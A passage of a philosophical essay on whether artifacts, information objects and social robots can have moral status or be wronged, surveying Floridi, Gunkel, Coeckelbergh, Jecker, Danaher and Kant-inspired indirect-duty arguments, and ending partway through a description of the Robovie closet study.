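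Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen are less sure that the world is better for containing Diana's dress. They think we can say that people should preserve the dress without claiming that it improves the world. In their view, different valuable things call for different responses, such as love, respect or protection, and the right response to the dress is to cherish and preserve it. So there are at least two ways to explain why nobody should burn the dress or the pen, and neither depends on the object having a claim on anyone.

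In *The Pen, the Dress, and the Coat*, Tucker denies that any of these objects has final value. The pen matters because it helped bring about emancipation, and that help mattered only because emancipation was good. The pen's value therefore derives from the value of something else, which standard accounts of final value do not allow. He concludes that the objects have sentimental value, meaning they can stir people's feelings, and that this is always value for some person.

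He assumes that we cannot value a thing for its own sake if its value derives from something else. Family heirlooms make this doubtful. Tenen (2022), in *How Final and Non-Final Valuing Differ*, observes that people treat a relative's heirloom differently from a digital photograph of her, although both remind them of her. He argues that a definition of valuing something for its own sake should not exclude heirlooms from the start.

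Tucker's view would make it harder to treat the ring as a moral patient, because its value would be value for its wearer. But even if he is wrong and the ring has final value, that would not settle whether anyone could wrong it.

### Who is wronged when a painting burns

The phrase "intrinsic value" makes this further question easy to miss, because philosophers use it in two senses, which Himma separates in *There's Something about Mary*. In the first sense, a thing has intrinsic value if rational people typically value it as an end; in the second, if it is a moral patient and deserves respect. Pleasure has intrinsic value in the first sense, since people pursue it for its own sake. We may owe it to a person to respect her pleasure, but it would be a category mistake to think that we owe anything to pleasure itself.

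Himma's first sense concerns what people do value, whereas defenders of the dress think it is worth valuing. Pleasure is a counterexample either way, because it is both valued and worth having for its own sake. Tenen makes a related point about the word "sake". Acting for a friend's sake means acting for her good, but valuing a pleasure for its own sake means only that we don't value it for the sake of something else. The pleasure has no good that we could serve.

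The blog post *Three (or Four) Distinctions in Goodness* (2009) adds a third question to Korsgaard's two: do we have reasons on an object's behalf, or does the object contribute its value to something larger? The wearer of the ring could value it for its own sake and still think the reason to keep it safe holds on her own behalf, or on behalf of her marriage.

Suppose a jeweller carelessly melts the ring while cleaning it and secretly returns an exact copy. He wrongs the wearer both by being careless and by deceiving her. He has wronged her even if she never finds out, and we can explain why without claiming that he also wronged the ring.

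An object can be irreplaceable even to someone who values it entirely for another person's sake. Tenen imagines that Candace, while moving house, loses her partner's ring, a gift from the partner's grandmother. Candace values the ring only because it gives her partner joy and a connection with the past, but she has to find that very ring to put things right. So being irreplaceable does not give the ring the dignity that Kant reserved for persons.

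If Clara burns a painting that belongs to a museum, she wrongs the museum, and perhaps the public. If she burns one that she owns but has promised to exhibit, she wrongs whoever she promised. But suppose she finds a masterpiece behind a wall in her own house and burns it to see what colour the flames will be. The painter died centuries ago, and nobody else knows the painting exists.

Some people will say that Clara wrongs the painter, or everyone who might have enjoyed the picture. A Kantian may say that she fails in a duty to herself. If none of this is convincing, we can still say that she acted badly because she destroyed something splendid for a trivial reason, and that criticism does not need a victim. Someone who thinks that every wrong act must wrong somebody will have to find a victim or admit that Clara's act, though deplorable, was not strictly wrong. They cannot simply assume that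 the victim is the painting, because whether a painting can be wronged is the question at issue.

### Floridi's information ethics

Luciano Floridi thinks that the painting is this kind of thing, and that everything else is too. His theory, information ethics, treats whatever exists as an information object, meaning a bundle of data about its features together with rules for how it behaves. *On the Intrinsic Value of Information Objects and the Infosphere* explains the idea with a chess pawn. The piece's colour, position and rules for moving make it a pawn, so a cork could replace it without affecting the game. Similarly, we can describe a woman called Mary as a human being, an animal, a physical body or, most abstractly, an information object.

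The moral principle is that every information object has a minimal claim to persist and to flourish. Weightier considerations can override the claim, but without them nobody should destroy or degrade the object. Floridi calls such destruction or degradation "entropy", a word he does not use in the physicist's sense. Brey (2008), in *Do We Have Moral Duties Towards Information Objects?*, lists the resulting duties as not causing entropy, preventing it, removing it, and promoting the flourishing of information objects and of their whole environment. (Floridi and his colleague Jeff Sanders also argue that computer programs can be moral agents, which is a separate claim.)

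Floridi imagines Mary losing one capacity after another until she has no working brain. Most people think she would still deserve some respect, but Kant's appeal to reason does not explain why. Floridi infers that respect must rest on something more general. He sees no good grounds for stopping at sentience or life, since people already respect some lifeless things for themselves, so he concludes that respect rests on existence. He adds that ethics has steadily widened its concern, from citizens to the whole biosphere.

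Brey accepts that respect extends beyond human beings, even to some inanimate objects, but he finds two mistakes in the last step of the argument. The first is to infer that whatever deserves respect has intrinsic value. A flag may deserve respect because of what it symbolizes, but without that meaning it would be an ordinary piece of cloth. The second is to generalize from some objects to all. Organisms, rocks and works of art might each have intrinsic value for a different reason, with no common feature that explains it. Earlier extensions of ethics do not justify this one, because each needed reasons that applied to the beings in question, and this one does too.

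Brey also objects that the theory values all information objects equally, so that a human being counts for no more than a vat of toxic waste. Floridi can reply that people have additional worth, and that the vat's claim is so slight that almost anything overrides it. But Brey holds that this additional worth comes from outside the theory, and that the theory therefore gives little guidance when claims conflict.

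A defender could answer that Floridi only needs to set a minimum. Himma explains that even a being with minimal moral status cannot permissibly be destroyed for just any reason, because otherwise its status would make no practical difference. He suggests that destroying it for no reason at all would be ruled out. Floridi must therefore say that idly grinding a pebble to dust wrongs the pebble at least slightly. He can say this consistently, but few people who don't already accept his theory will agree.

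Himma's more basic objection is that an information object, which he takes to be a set of propositions describing something, is abstract. Mary has a body and a location, but the set of propositions describing her has neither, so respecting one need not involve respecting the other. Similarly, Clara's fire destroys the painting's canvas, but the propositions describing how it looked are still true. If those propositions are the moral patient, the fire hasn't harmed it.

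Floridi answers that describing Mary as an information object does not mean that she is only an information object. On this reading, the claim belongs to Mary herself, under a very abstract description. But as Himma remarks, we can describe anything this way, and it is not clear why being describable this way should give a thing a claim. Elsewhere Floridi defends the view that reality ultimately consists of information. Brey thinks this could conceivably be true but finds no compelling argument for it, and he asks why mere differences between things should give anything value.

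Adam (2008) offers a further defence in *Ethics for Things*, drawing on actor-network theory, an approach in sociology that treats both people and things as participants in networks. She sees a wider trend towards accommodating non-human things in our moral and social networks. But being part of such a network is not enough to make a thing a moral patient. For example, we owe nothing to a speed bump, even though it changes how people drive and may save lives.

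Brey would prefer to keep Floridi's conclusion that inanimate objects deserve respect but drop the claim that they have intrinsic value. On his view, they deserve respect because they are useful, symbolic or dear to people, and deserving respect is enough to make something a moral patient. His own example of a gift from a lover counts against this. He says that we respect the gift for its owner's sake and not for its own, which would make the duty indirect and the owner the moral patient.

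### Buildings, tools and files

Some environmental philosophers also argue for moral concern for artifacts. Hoły-Łuczaj (2017), in *Artifacts and the Problem of Ethical Extensionism*, describes a movement that criticizes older environmental thought for caring about forests and rivers but not about the buildings and tools that surround most people every day. On her account, these philosophers say that neglecting artifacts alienates people from what they have made and encourages them to treat it thoughtlessly. Steven Vogel, a leading figure in the movement and the author of *Thinking like a Mall* (2015), wants people to stop exploiting their surroundings unreflectively for human needs alone, but he calls his case for counting artifacts as moral patients preliminary.

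Hoły-Łuczaj tries to extend moral consideration to what she calls usable things, individual physical objects that people made for some function. She borrows the word "concretes" from the Polish philosopher Tadeusz Kotarbiński, who used it for any object with a place in space and time and physical characteristics, whether a person or a watch. Human beings can destroy such a thing irreversibly, so that it can no longer be what it was even if its material survives. She thinks this possibility should stir our moral imagination and could mark the boundary of what counts morally.

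Digital files fall outside that boundary. A perfect copy of a file is as good as the original, and the same file can exist in many places at once, so people are much less likely to destroy it for good. It is hard to say what the shopkeeper has lost if she deletes the software agent and reinstalls it from a backup, but if she crushes the robot dog and buys another of the same model, the first dog is gone. This is almost the reverse of Floridi's view, on which a program is as good an example of a moral patient as a table.

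The contrast is less sharp than she needs it to be. A novelist who drops a laptop into a lake may lose the only copy of her book, as permanently as if a manuscript had burned. It would also be odd if making a backup stopped the book from counting morally.

Mass-produced objects raise the opposite problem. Hoły-Łuczaj says that every artifact is a unique, irreplaceable individual, even if a factory makes thousands like it. In one sense this is true of the hammer from the hardware shop, but it is equally true of every paper cup. Irreversible destruction matters when the object was worth keeping, and being a particular object does not make the hammer worth keeping.

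She could answer that a broken hammer can no longer fulfil its identity as a hammer. She regards use as a kind of cooperation in which a thing shows what it is, but use also wears the thing out, so she asks how people might balance the two. Her view is close to Basl's account of teleological interests, and it faces the difficulty that the user may be the one who benefits when the hammer works. She also makes a strong claim when she rejects the distinction between damage and harm as vague, because a distinction can have unclear cases and still separate a chipped vase from an injured child.

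Much of what she recommends does not depend on the answer. She wants people to repair things, find new uses for old tyres and furniture, and stop buying what they will never use. She would have them destroy or recycle dangerous objects such as bombs. She also says that a picture of what things are is better understood as part of people's motivation than as a logical justification for ethics. People who saw their belongings as individuals might well look after them better, which would be a reason to encourage that view but would not show that the belongings are moral patients.

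Valuing a thing can get in the way of treating it properly. Many households keep broken phones and laptops in drawers instead of recycling them. Some owners are attached to the device, and others think it may be useful one day or is worth more than anyone would pay. A phone may also keep a derivative value from the larger system it was once part of. These reasons explain the hoarding, but the phone should still go to a recycler, who will take it apart.

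### From "ought not to be destroyed" to "is owed preservation"

The argument that would turn final value into moral status has two steps.

1. The painting is valuable for its own sake.
2. So nobody ought to destroy it without a good enough reason.
3. So we owe it to the painting not to destroy it without such a reason.

The step from the first line to the second is plausible for most paintings but does not hold for everything, because caring about something for its own sake does not always mean wanting it to continue. In *Engaging with the Past*, Matthes questions the common assumption that we should preserve whatever we value for its history. Some things are valuable partly because they do not last, such as the sand mandalas that Buddhist monks make and then sweep away. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, whom Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen quote, gives the case of someone who loves a gravely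 ill man and may wish, out of love, that he die quickly.

In Clara's case, however, the second line is hard to deny. The argument needs another premise to reach the third. The simplest candidate is that whenever we ought to protect a thing for its own sake, we owe that protection to the thing. This would make the step valid, but it relies on confusing the two meanings of "sake". It would also mean that we could owe something to a pleasure, or to a particular performance of a song that someone enjoys for its own sake.

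A far more plausible premise is that we owe protection to a thing if the reason we ought to protect it is that destroying it would be bad for it. This explains why we owe protection to a child. To apply the premise to the painting, one would have to show that the painting has a good of its own and that this good is the reason nobody should burn it.

Basl's account of teleological interests might provide the first part, because a painting's colours, like a hammer's parts, are there for their effects. But it would not provide the second. People who explain why Clara should not have burned the picture mention its beauty, its age or the skill that went into it, not any setback to the painting's ends. A cheap hotel print has the same sort of ends, and hardly anyone would object if she burned that.

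One could instead make the argument valid by adding a premise, such as Floridi's principle, that gives objects a claim without appeal to their good. But the painting's claim would then come from its existence, which it shares with the hotel print and the ashes, and not from its final value.

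## Moral status from relationships and from behaviour

Paro is a robot shaped like a baby seal, made as a companion for elderly people. Its users stroke it, talk to it as people talk to babies, and take care that it does not fall, though they usually know it is a machine. According to arguments from interests, value and existence, something in the object must justify such care, and objects that feel nothing have little that could. Philosophers who hold the relational view think moral status arises instead from how people relate to a being, so the care that people give Paro may be the source of its moral status.

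### Doubts about the properties view

The view's best-known defenders are Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel. They oppose the properties view, on which moral status depends on a being's own features, such as sentience. To apply the properties view, we have to know which property counts and whether a given being has it. In *The Moral Standing of Machines* (2013), Coeckelbergh doubts that we can be sure of either, because there is no "Book of Values" in which to look up whether suffering or something else matters, and nobody can observe another being's suffering directly.

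In *Thinking unwise*, Nicholas Barrow reports Gunkel's related complaint that even people who name the same property may not mean the same thing. For example, Floridi and Sanders call a program autonomous if it can change its state without directly responding to an interaction. Hakli and Mäkelä also require it to perceive its surroundings and learn from experience.

Coeckelbergh adds that even certainty about what Paro is would not bring people's treatment of it into line with their beliefs about it. A defender of the properties view can only ask them, "Don't you know this is a machine?" They already know that, and the question doesn't explain what they experience.

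Gunkel's alternative starts from the French philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, who held that ethics comes before any theory of what exists. On his account, when I meet another person, she makes a demand on me before I have worked out what sort of being she is. He called this the appeal of her "face". Levinas had only human beings in mind, but Gunkel writes that "anything might take on a face", including a robot.

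Moral philosophers generally ask what a being is and infer from that how we ought to treat it. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh (2025), in *A Relational Approach to Moral Standing*, reverse this order and argue that we first decide, in dealing with a being, whether it matters, and then "find" in it the properties that justify the decision.

1. We cannot establish which property gives a being moral status, or be certain which beings have that property.
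2. In practice we respond to a being before we classify it, and we ascribe morally important properties to it afterwards.
3. So moral status does not rest on properties that we discover beforehand.
4. It arises instead in the relationship, from how the being appears to us and how we respond to it.
5. So a robot can have moral status even if nobody can show that it feels anything.

In a 2014 paper on animals, Coeckelbergh and Gunkel identify naming an animal and letting it live in the house as two things that draw it into the moral circle. The robot dog's owner may well have done both, so the robot dog is a promising candidate for moral status based on relationships.

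Gunkel wants to open Levinas's category of the "other" to machines, as part of a wider attack on the division into persons and things. Coeckelbergh says he is not straightforwardly claiming that robots should count as others, and he doubts that people will ever have that kind of ethical relation with them. He is more interested in what shapes people's responses to robots in advance. How Paro appears to someone depends on whether those around her call it a companion or a machine, whether they encourage the attachment, and the habits of her culture. Levinas's picture of two parties face to face leaves out these influences. In later work, Coeckelbergh adds that people partly create moral status by declaring it.

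He also warns against replacing a list of properties with a list of relations, because the same doubts would arise about the relations. If an elderly person already treats her Paro robot as a pet or a baby, he thinks her attachment needs discussing, not the robot's moral standing.

### What doubt about other minds can show

Doubt about whether a being has a property does not show that the property is irrelevant. An anaesthetist who is unsure whether her patient can feel the knife is troubled by the doubt because pain bears on what she should do.

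Coeckelbergh concedes part of this. He accepts Steve Torrance's comment that the demand for certainty is itself part of the way of thinking Coeckelbergh wants to leave behind. He says we already know a good deal about others from dealing with them, even if we cannot put it into words. But if we can manage without certainty, so can those who think moral status depends on sentience. Müller points to the research on whether fish feel pain. The evidence in that research comes from the fish's behaviour and inner structure, not from how we decide to respond to them.

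The second premise may well be true as a claim about psychology. In a 1944 study by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, people watched a film of two triangles and a circle moving about, and nearly all of them described the shapes as living beings, mostly as people. But a response that comes before classification can still be wrong. Someone who comes home in the dark may react to a coat on a hook as if it were an intruder, then correct her reaction when she recognises the coat.

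Henrik Skaug Sætra makes a version of this objection, calling the relational view a camouflaged properties view because how we relate to something depends on what it is like. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh reply that they never meant to do without properties. In their view, properties matter as they appear to us within a relationship, and we can never access what a thing is in itself.

Sebastian Köhler (2023), in *Can We Have Moral Status for Robots on the Cheap?*, describes an experiment that makes this reply hard to accept. Children aged nine to fifteen spent about a quarter of an hour with Robovie, a humanoid robot that chatted, played a game and asked for a hug. An adult then ordered Robovie into a closet, and it protested that the closet was dark and lonely. A person in another room was operating it by remote control, which we can find out even if we have no access to Robovie as it is in itself.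 Köhler thinks that anyone who learns about the remote control will stop believing that Robovie deserves moral consideration, even if they still feel sympathy for it.

Köhler suggests how a relationist might handle such cases. On one theory of colour, a thing is red if it looks red to suitable observers in suitable conditions. Similarly, a thing might have moral status if it prompts moral regard in suitable conditions, and conditions would not be suitable if we were mistaken about the thing's mind. He allows that a magnificent oak might prompt another kind of regard that doesn't involve attributing a mind to it. But to say when we are mistaken about minds, we need to know something about which things have them, and the relational view was attractive partly because it seemed not to require that knowledge.

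### People to whom nobody relates

Müller reconstructs the relational view as the claim that whatever a person feels responsible for has moral status. He likes nice pencils and expects people to treat them with care, so on this view pencils would have moral status, which he finds close to absurd. They would not gain moral status if he endorsed the feeling on reflection or if others shared it. A society of pencil-worshippers could ask visitors to respect its customs, but could not ask them to conclude that pencils are moral patients.

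Gunkel could answer that treasuring an object is different from feeling that it has a claim on you. The wearer of the wedding ring treasures it without feeling that it has a claim on her. But the pencil-worshippers presumably do feel such a claim, and the relational view gives an outsider no obvious way to say that they are mistaken.

A worse problem is that if moral status comes from relationships, someone to whom nobody relates has none. Barrow, who takes the point from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, says that an account of moral status should give every moral agent a reason to protect the being, whereas a relationship gives a reason only to those in it. His example is Jibo, a household robot whose makers advertised it as something between a thing and a member of the family. He asks on what grounds Jibo's owner could condemn someone who mistreated the robot but had no relationship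 with it or its owner.

In Jibo's case, we may be content to say that the stranger wrongs the owner, but we can't explain wrongs to human beings this way. A manufacturer who poisons a stream wrongs the hermit who drinks from it, even if the two never meet and nobody else remembers that the hermit exists. A relationist can reply that our culture already counts every human being as someone who matters, so the hermit has a relationship with all of us. But this makes the hermit's protection depend on the culture. The slave in Gaius's *Institutes* had many relationships, and these made him property.

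Gunkel and Coeckelbergh deny that their view means anything goes. They argue that once a society has established a being's moral status, it is a social fact that no individual can change at will, and that the community's language limits what anyone can sensibly say about it. This answers the complaint that moral status would depend on personal whim, but the rule that a blow to a slave wronged only his master was also a stable social fact. They also appeal to what Charles Ess calls ethical pluralism, in which different cultures interpret shared norms differently. Barrow objects that pluralism needs a norm for judging between interpretations, and that such a norm would be the kind of fixed standard Gunkel rejects.

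Gunkel and Coeckelbergh want to criticize such practices. They argue that the powerful have used properties like rationality to exclude others, and that industrial farming "defaces" animals by treating them as raw material. Levinas's idea might support the criticism. If the slave's face makes a demand whether or not the master heeds it, then a master who ignores it is at fault. But then the demand exists before the master responds, so the response cannot create it. We would then need to know which beings make such demands, and whether the robot dog does or only seems to.

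A more modest relationist could say that a relationship is sufficient but not necessary for moral status, and that the hermit and the slave have it because they are sentient. This avoids excluding them, but it does not strengthen the case that the robot dog has moral status.

Barrow also accuses Gunkel of the human-centredness that Gunkel criticizes in others. Gunkel complains that human beings are both judge and jury on who counts, but on his own view they still decide, case by case, and choose whom to invite into their homes. Coeckelbergh made a similar remark in a review of one of Gunkel's books. The charge is fair to Gunkel but is only a weak objection to his view, because any verdict we reach about robots will be a human one. The more important question is whether anything besides our decision could make the verdict right or wrong.

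### Jecker on valued relationships

In *Can we wrong a robot?*, the bioethicist Nancy Jecker (2023) asks whether we can act towards robots in ways that would be wrong "to the robot". She distinguishes three bases for moral standing: a being's intrinsic properties, people's responses to it, and the values that lie in relationships. She develops the third. According to the University of Washington's *Social robots deserve our appreciation, bioethicist says*, she grants that pet robots and androids may lack consciousness, but argues that relationships with them may be highly valuable, especially in ageing societies where many people live alone. She argues that this may justify treating the robots with respect as contributors to those relationships. She excludes assembly-line robots and robot vacuum cleaners, which she regards as simple instruments.

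This view is more moderate than Gunkel's because it doesn't require anyone to give up the idea that consciousness matters. It also explains more than a rule against damaging other people's property would, since it gives an owner some reason not to kick his own robot pet down the stairs if he and the robot have a relationship worth having.

It is less clear that he wrongs the robot. The relationship seems one-sided, since the owner may love the robot dog but the dog does not love him back. We can still have obligations in a one-sided relationship. Parents owe a great deal to a newborn who gives nothing in return, and a nurse owes care to a patient in a coma who will never know her. But the newborn and the patient can each be harmed if the parent or nurse behaves badly. Barrow recounts that soldiers gave a military robot called Boomer a funeral and two medals. Their grief was real, but if Boomer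 felt nothing, the ceremony could not have made anything better for it.

If the relationship is valuable because of what it does for the owner, the owner's reason to treat the robot well resembles the wearer's reason to look after her ring. That reason can be strong even if the owner owes nothing to the object. Jecker could reply that the relationship is valuable for its own sake and that the robot, unlike the ring, is a party to it. We would still need to explain why damaging a valuable relationship wrongs one of the parties. In a friendship, it wrongs the friend because the friend minds, or is at least worse off.

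Jecker draws on two traditions in which people revere things that Westerners think of as inanimate. Sherpas in Nepal revere the Himalayas, and followers of Shinto, a Japanese belief system, hold that *kami*, spirits or gods, inhabit all things. The two examples support different conclusions. Someone who believes that a spirit inhabits a robot believes that there is somebody there to offend, so does not see it as a mere machine. Awe at a mountain doesn't require believing this, but it is also compatible with thinking that nobody can wrong a mountain.

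### Müller's derived moral status

Müller thinks it would be wrong to step on his pencil or on the flag of his football club, because doing so does something morally relevant to him. He suggests that one could call this a "derived moral status". The phrase is a little misleading, because the duty is indirect and people owe it to Müller rather than to the object. Derived status covers a good deal of what Jecker wants to protect. A nurse who throws a resident's Paro across the room wrongs the resident, and the wrong is worse the more the resident cares about the robot. Derived status does not cover an owner who kicks his own robot when nobody else cares about it, although we may still judge him for kicking it.

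Müller also asks what exactly would have the moral status. A robot has a body, but many AI systems have no particular body and nothing else that would make them one individual. He says that engineers usually aim for a system that works, and that intelligent behaviour comes from many parts interacting with their surroundings. Suppose the shopkeeper's software agent runs on rented computers, passes some of its work to other programs, and starts a second copy of itself in busy weeks. If we owed the agent something, we would have to decide whether we owed it to the copy, the program or the whole arrangement.

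Relationists can judge what counts as one individual by how a system appears, an answer that defenders of sentience lack. A companion program with a name and a steady manner appears as one individual to the person who talks to it. But a company may use a single program to play a million companions. If it replaces the program overnight and keeps the names, the users will not notice, and the relational view seems to imply that each companion has survived.

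### Danaher's ethical behaviourism

In *Welcoming Robots into the Moral Circle*, John Danaher bases a robot's moral status on what it does rather than on how people feel about it. He calls this theory ethical behaviourism and argues for it as follows.

1. If a robot behaves roughly like a being that people widely agree has significant moral status, it is right to grant the robot the same status.
2. Robots can behave roughly like such beings.
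3. So it can be right to grant robots significant moral status.

He thinks this is compatible with the relational view, but that a name or a place in the home cannot be necessary for moral status. If a robot behaved just like a human being, it would be strange to deny it that status because nobody had named it.

Danaher's ethical behaviourism is a theory about evidence, and an ethical behaviourist can accept that sentience is what ultimately gives animals and people their moral status. When a dog yelps and recoils, we believe that it feels pain. Nobody can observe the pain itself, so Danaher thinks that such behaviour must be sufficient reason to believe in it. When he writes that what goes on inside does not matter ethically, he means that it cannot outweigh the evidence of consistent behaviour.

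Danaher tests this on philosophical zombies, imaginary beings that look and act exactly like us but have no experiences. He says that we should treat them as we treat anyone else, because outward signs are our only way to tell whether they have experiences. When a reviewer asked about a confirmed zombie, he replied that nothing could confirm that a being is one. His theory is therefore about when we may no longer assume that an artifact feels nothing. If moral status depends on sentience, the theory gives no reason to think that we owe anything to an artifact that does feel nothing.

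Müller replies that we may have sufficient grounds to believe that a robot has moral status even though it has none. Danaher can accept this, since justified beliefs are sometimes false. Someone who torments a perfect imitation of a dog would then be acting recklessly, even if the imitation turned out to have no moral status.

How closely a robot must resemble a being with moral status depends on which being it is compared with. Danaher notes that many people grant some moral status to chickens and mice, which do fairly little, and robots may soon match them. He leans towards a low threshold, because excluding a being that deserves concern seems worse than including one that does not. Müller thinks such caution has limits, because our lack of absolute certainty that trees aren't sentient surely doesn't mean we should treat them as sentient. Including too much can also do harm. If a boulder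 were about to crush a person and a robot, and there was time to save only one, giving them equal status could lead someone to save the robot and let the person die.

### Machines built to imitate feeling

Danaher tests for pretence by checking whether behaviour is consistent. If a friend limps into your office complaining about his leg, and the next day you see him running up and down the street, his further behaviour gives you reason to think he was faking. The robot dog would fail a test like this if it whimpered as pitifully after bumping into the sofa as after a kick, and never favoured the leg afterwards.

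Suppose the makers design the next robot dog to limp for days after a kick, avoid the person who kicked it and lose interest in its ball, because real dogs in pain behave this way. By Danaher's standard, this behaviour begins to look like good evidence of pain. Smids (2020), in *Danaher's Ethical Behaviourism*, argues that the strongest version of the theory relies on inference to the best explanation, which means believing whatever best explains what we observe. Pain best explains why a living dog limps and keeps its distance, but the makers' plan explains the same behaviour in the robot whether or not it feels anything.

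Danaher considers a similar objection from Michael Hauskeller, who says that a robot's programming gives us an alternative explanation of its behaviour. Danaher answers that parents may one day design their children through genetic engineering, and nobody would deny those children moral status. This shows that a designed being can have moral status, but Hauskeller's point is about what the behaviour is evidence of. A designed child still cries because she is in pain, whereas a robot's programming might explain its cries without any pain.

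Danaher's other example has the same weakness. He imagines someone who learns that their spouse of twenty years is an alien made of silicon, and rightly says that this is no reason to withdraw the spouse's moral status. But nobody built the spouse to seem loving, so love remains the best explanation of how the spouse behaved.

The relational view is at least as vulnerable to imitation. *Dangerous liaisons* (2025) argues that we often misjudge how we morally relate to others, and that social AI increases this risk because its developers design it to evoke moral responses. If so, we need another criterion for which relationships confer moral status. Without one, a company that profits from its customers' attachment to a machine could create moral claims for the machine by making it more endearing.

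The difficulty remains when a system is trained instead of programmed response by response. A program trained on a vast amount of human writing may complain of pain convincingly because people complain of pain in that writing. This does not show that the program feels nothing, but its complaint is much weaker evidence of pain than the same words from a person, so there is reason to look at how the program works.

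Danaher can allow this because he counts the observable workings of the brain as behaviour. Müller remarks that this is no longer really behaviourism, since behaviourists refused to consider internal workings. Köhler shows why Danaher needs to include them. He imagines a machine that acts exactly like a particular person by looking up the person's response to every situation they could meet. The machine has no mind, and few people would hesitate to save the person before the machine. Danaher can exclude the machine because nothing inside it works like a brain.

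But then, Köhler argues, Danaher's theory agrees with functionalism, the view that to have a mind is to have states that play the right roles between input, output and one another. Whether it is plausible to grant moral status to everything that passes Danaher's test depends on whether functionalism is true. Köhler contrasts functionalism with a theory on which mental states need a history of natural selection, as hearts do on Wright's account of function. On that theory, an android that matched us in everything it did, and in how its parts worked together, would still have no mental states, so its behaviour, however consistent, would be no evidence of pain.

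## Duties about things that are owed to people

There may be a good reason not to kick the robot dog even if its whimper is no evidence of pain. Someone who gets used to ignoring whimpers might also ignore them from a real dog or a child. The duty not to kick the robot dog would then be an indirect duty, like Anna's duty to be careful with Ben's vase, but it would bind the robot's owner as much as anyone else.

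### Kant on animals and crystals

In the *Metaphysics of Morals* (6:442-443), Kant argued that people owe it to themselves not to treat animals cruelly or wantonly destroy beautiful things in nature. He held that cruelty to animals dulls our sympathy with their suffering and so weakens a natural disposition that helps us behave well towards other people. Wantonly destroying beautiful things in nature weakens our tendency to love something, such as a crystal or a plant, without wanting to use it. Kant did not think this tendency was itself moral, but he thought it prepared the way for morality.

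These duties are demanding. In a passage that the teaching site Higher Philosophy quotes from Mary Gregor's translation, Kant allows people to kill animals quickly and painlessly and to make them work within their capacities. He abhors agonizing experiments done for mere speculation when the same end could be reached another way. He also includes among these duties gratitude to an old horse or dog for its long service, as if the animal were a member of the household.

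Kant thinks that a person can have a duty to be grateful to an old horse, but that he owes this duty to himself. People naturally suppose that they owe it to the horse, which Kant regards as mistaking a duty about the horse for a duty to it, a confusion he calls an "amphiboly". *Duties Regarding Nature* quotes Kant's view that we can owe a duty only to a person whom we can encounter in experience. A horse is not a person, and we cannot encounter God in experience, so Kant treats religion, too, as a duty that people owe to themselves.

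One can accept that people make this mistake without accepting Kant's conditions. The robot dog's owner may feel strongly that she must not hurt it, and she may be right, but owe this duty to somebody else. Her feeling therefore can't show whether the robot dog is a moral patient. To show that it isn't one, Kant needs his further premise that only a person's will can bind us.

Kant's examples of lifeless things that we have a duty not to destroy all come from nature, but his reason seems to apply to works of art as well. When Clara burns the masterpiece to see what colour the flames will be, she indulges the readiness to destroy beautiful things that Kant warns against, so he could say that she fails in a duty to herself even if nobody else is worse off. His reason is harder to apply to the hammer, which hardly anyone loves apart from its use.

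### From dogs to robot dogs

Kate Darling (2012), in *Extending Legal Protection to Social Robots*, asks whether the emotions people project onto robots could lead to limited legal protection for robot companions, modeled on animal abuse laws. She appeals to Kant's objection to cruelty to animals. In his lectures on ethics, Kant discusses a man who shoots his dog because it can no longer work. According to Kant, the man does not fail in any duty to the dog, but he damages his own humanity, because "he who is cruel to animals becomes hard also in his dealings with men".

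Applied to robots, the argument has these steps:

1. People respond to lifelike robots as if they were alive, even when they know that the robots are machines.
2. Because people respond in this way, abusing lifelike robots makes them harsher towards people and animals.
3. We ought to discourage whatever makes people harsher towards people and animals.
4. So we ought to discourage the abuse of lifelike robots.

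In *The Kant-Inspired Indirect Argument for Non-Sentient Robot Rights*, Flattery lists nearly twenty writers or groups of writers who have defended some version of this argument. He calls the protections they propose "indirect rights", because the reasons for granting them don't come from the robots themselves. The Montréal Declaration for Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence also opposes technology that encourages cruelty to robots that look and act like people or animals.

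David Levy made a related argument about setting an example, which Sweeney (2022) discusses alongside Darling's in *Why Indirect Harms do not Support Social Robot Rights*. Levy feared that children who see their parents scream at a robot or hit it might come to think that people may be treated the same way. This could happen even if the parents themselves became no harsher. Sweeney replies that children also see their parents shout at a laptop when it crashes, and nobody expects them to draw conclusions about human beings. Levy would be right only if children put robots in the same category as people in some respect.

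In *Why robots should not be treated like animals* (2018), Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio argue that comparing humanoid robots with animals is misleading about both the robots' moral status and how our treatment of them affects our treatment of one another. The blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2019) notes that the comparison usually involves pets and other domesticated animals. A sheepdog that is also a family pet has something in common with a companion robot. According to a summary by the University of Bergen, Johnson and Verdicchio grant that people become attached to both animals and robots, that people can train both, and that both can help or harm us, but they hold that robots, unlike animals, do not suffer.

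Kant's argument does not depend on animals having a claim on us, so Darling's does not depend on robots having one. She needs to assume only that abusing a robot affects the abuser as abusing an animal would. The fact that animals suffer and robots do not would be decisive if she were arguing that we owe something to robots because we owe something to animals. Johnson and Verdicchio can reply that this difference also matters to the argument she does make. On Kant's account, cruelty dulls our sympathy with an animal's suffering, but a person who kicks a robot, knowing that it feels nothing, isn't ignoring any suffering.

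Sweeney thinks social robots are better compared to fiction than to animals. On her view, a social robot is a mechanical object to which people add an imaginary character, so when we pity a robot vacuum cleaner stuck under the sofa, we are pitying the character. People leave a cinema in tears and laugh about it minutes later because they know the suffering was not real. She expects distress at the sight of a damaged robot to fade in the same way.

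Waycott, Barbosa Neves and Coghlan, in *Abusing a robot won't hurt it*, a short article for The Conversation, doubt that the comparison covers every robot. They imagine one that cannot talk but struggles, staggers, tries to flee and appeals to other people for help when somebody attacks it. They think such a robot might arouse stronger pity or cruelty than fictional characters do, and that how we treat it could therefore make us kinder or crueller to beings that do feel. Young children may be the most impressionable, and animals may be especially vulnerable because the law protects them so little.

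This seems right about one important difference. A film's audience does not have to decide anything, while someone hitting the robot with a stick has to decide whether to continue. But the argument does not show that this decision affects how he treats dogs.

### Do people respond to robots as if they were alive?

Two experiments, published in 2012 and 2015, are relevant to the first step of Darling's argument. Both used robots that are now old and could do little on their own.

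In one experiment, an adult ordered the robot Robovie into a closet. For *Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now*, Kahn, Kanda and colleagues (2012) recruited 90 children, 30 each aged nine, twelve and fifteen. They controlled Robovie remotely so that it could do things it could not yet do by itself, and they interviewed each child for 50 minutes afterwards.

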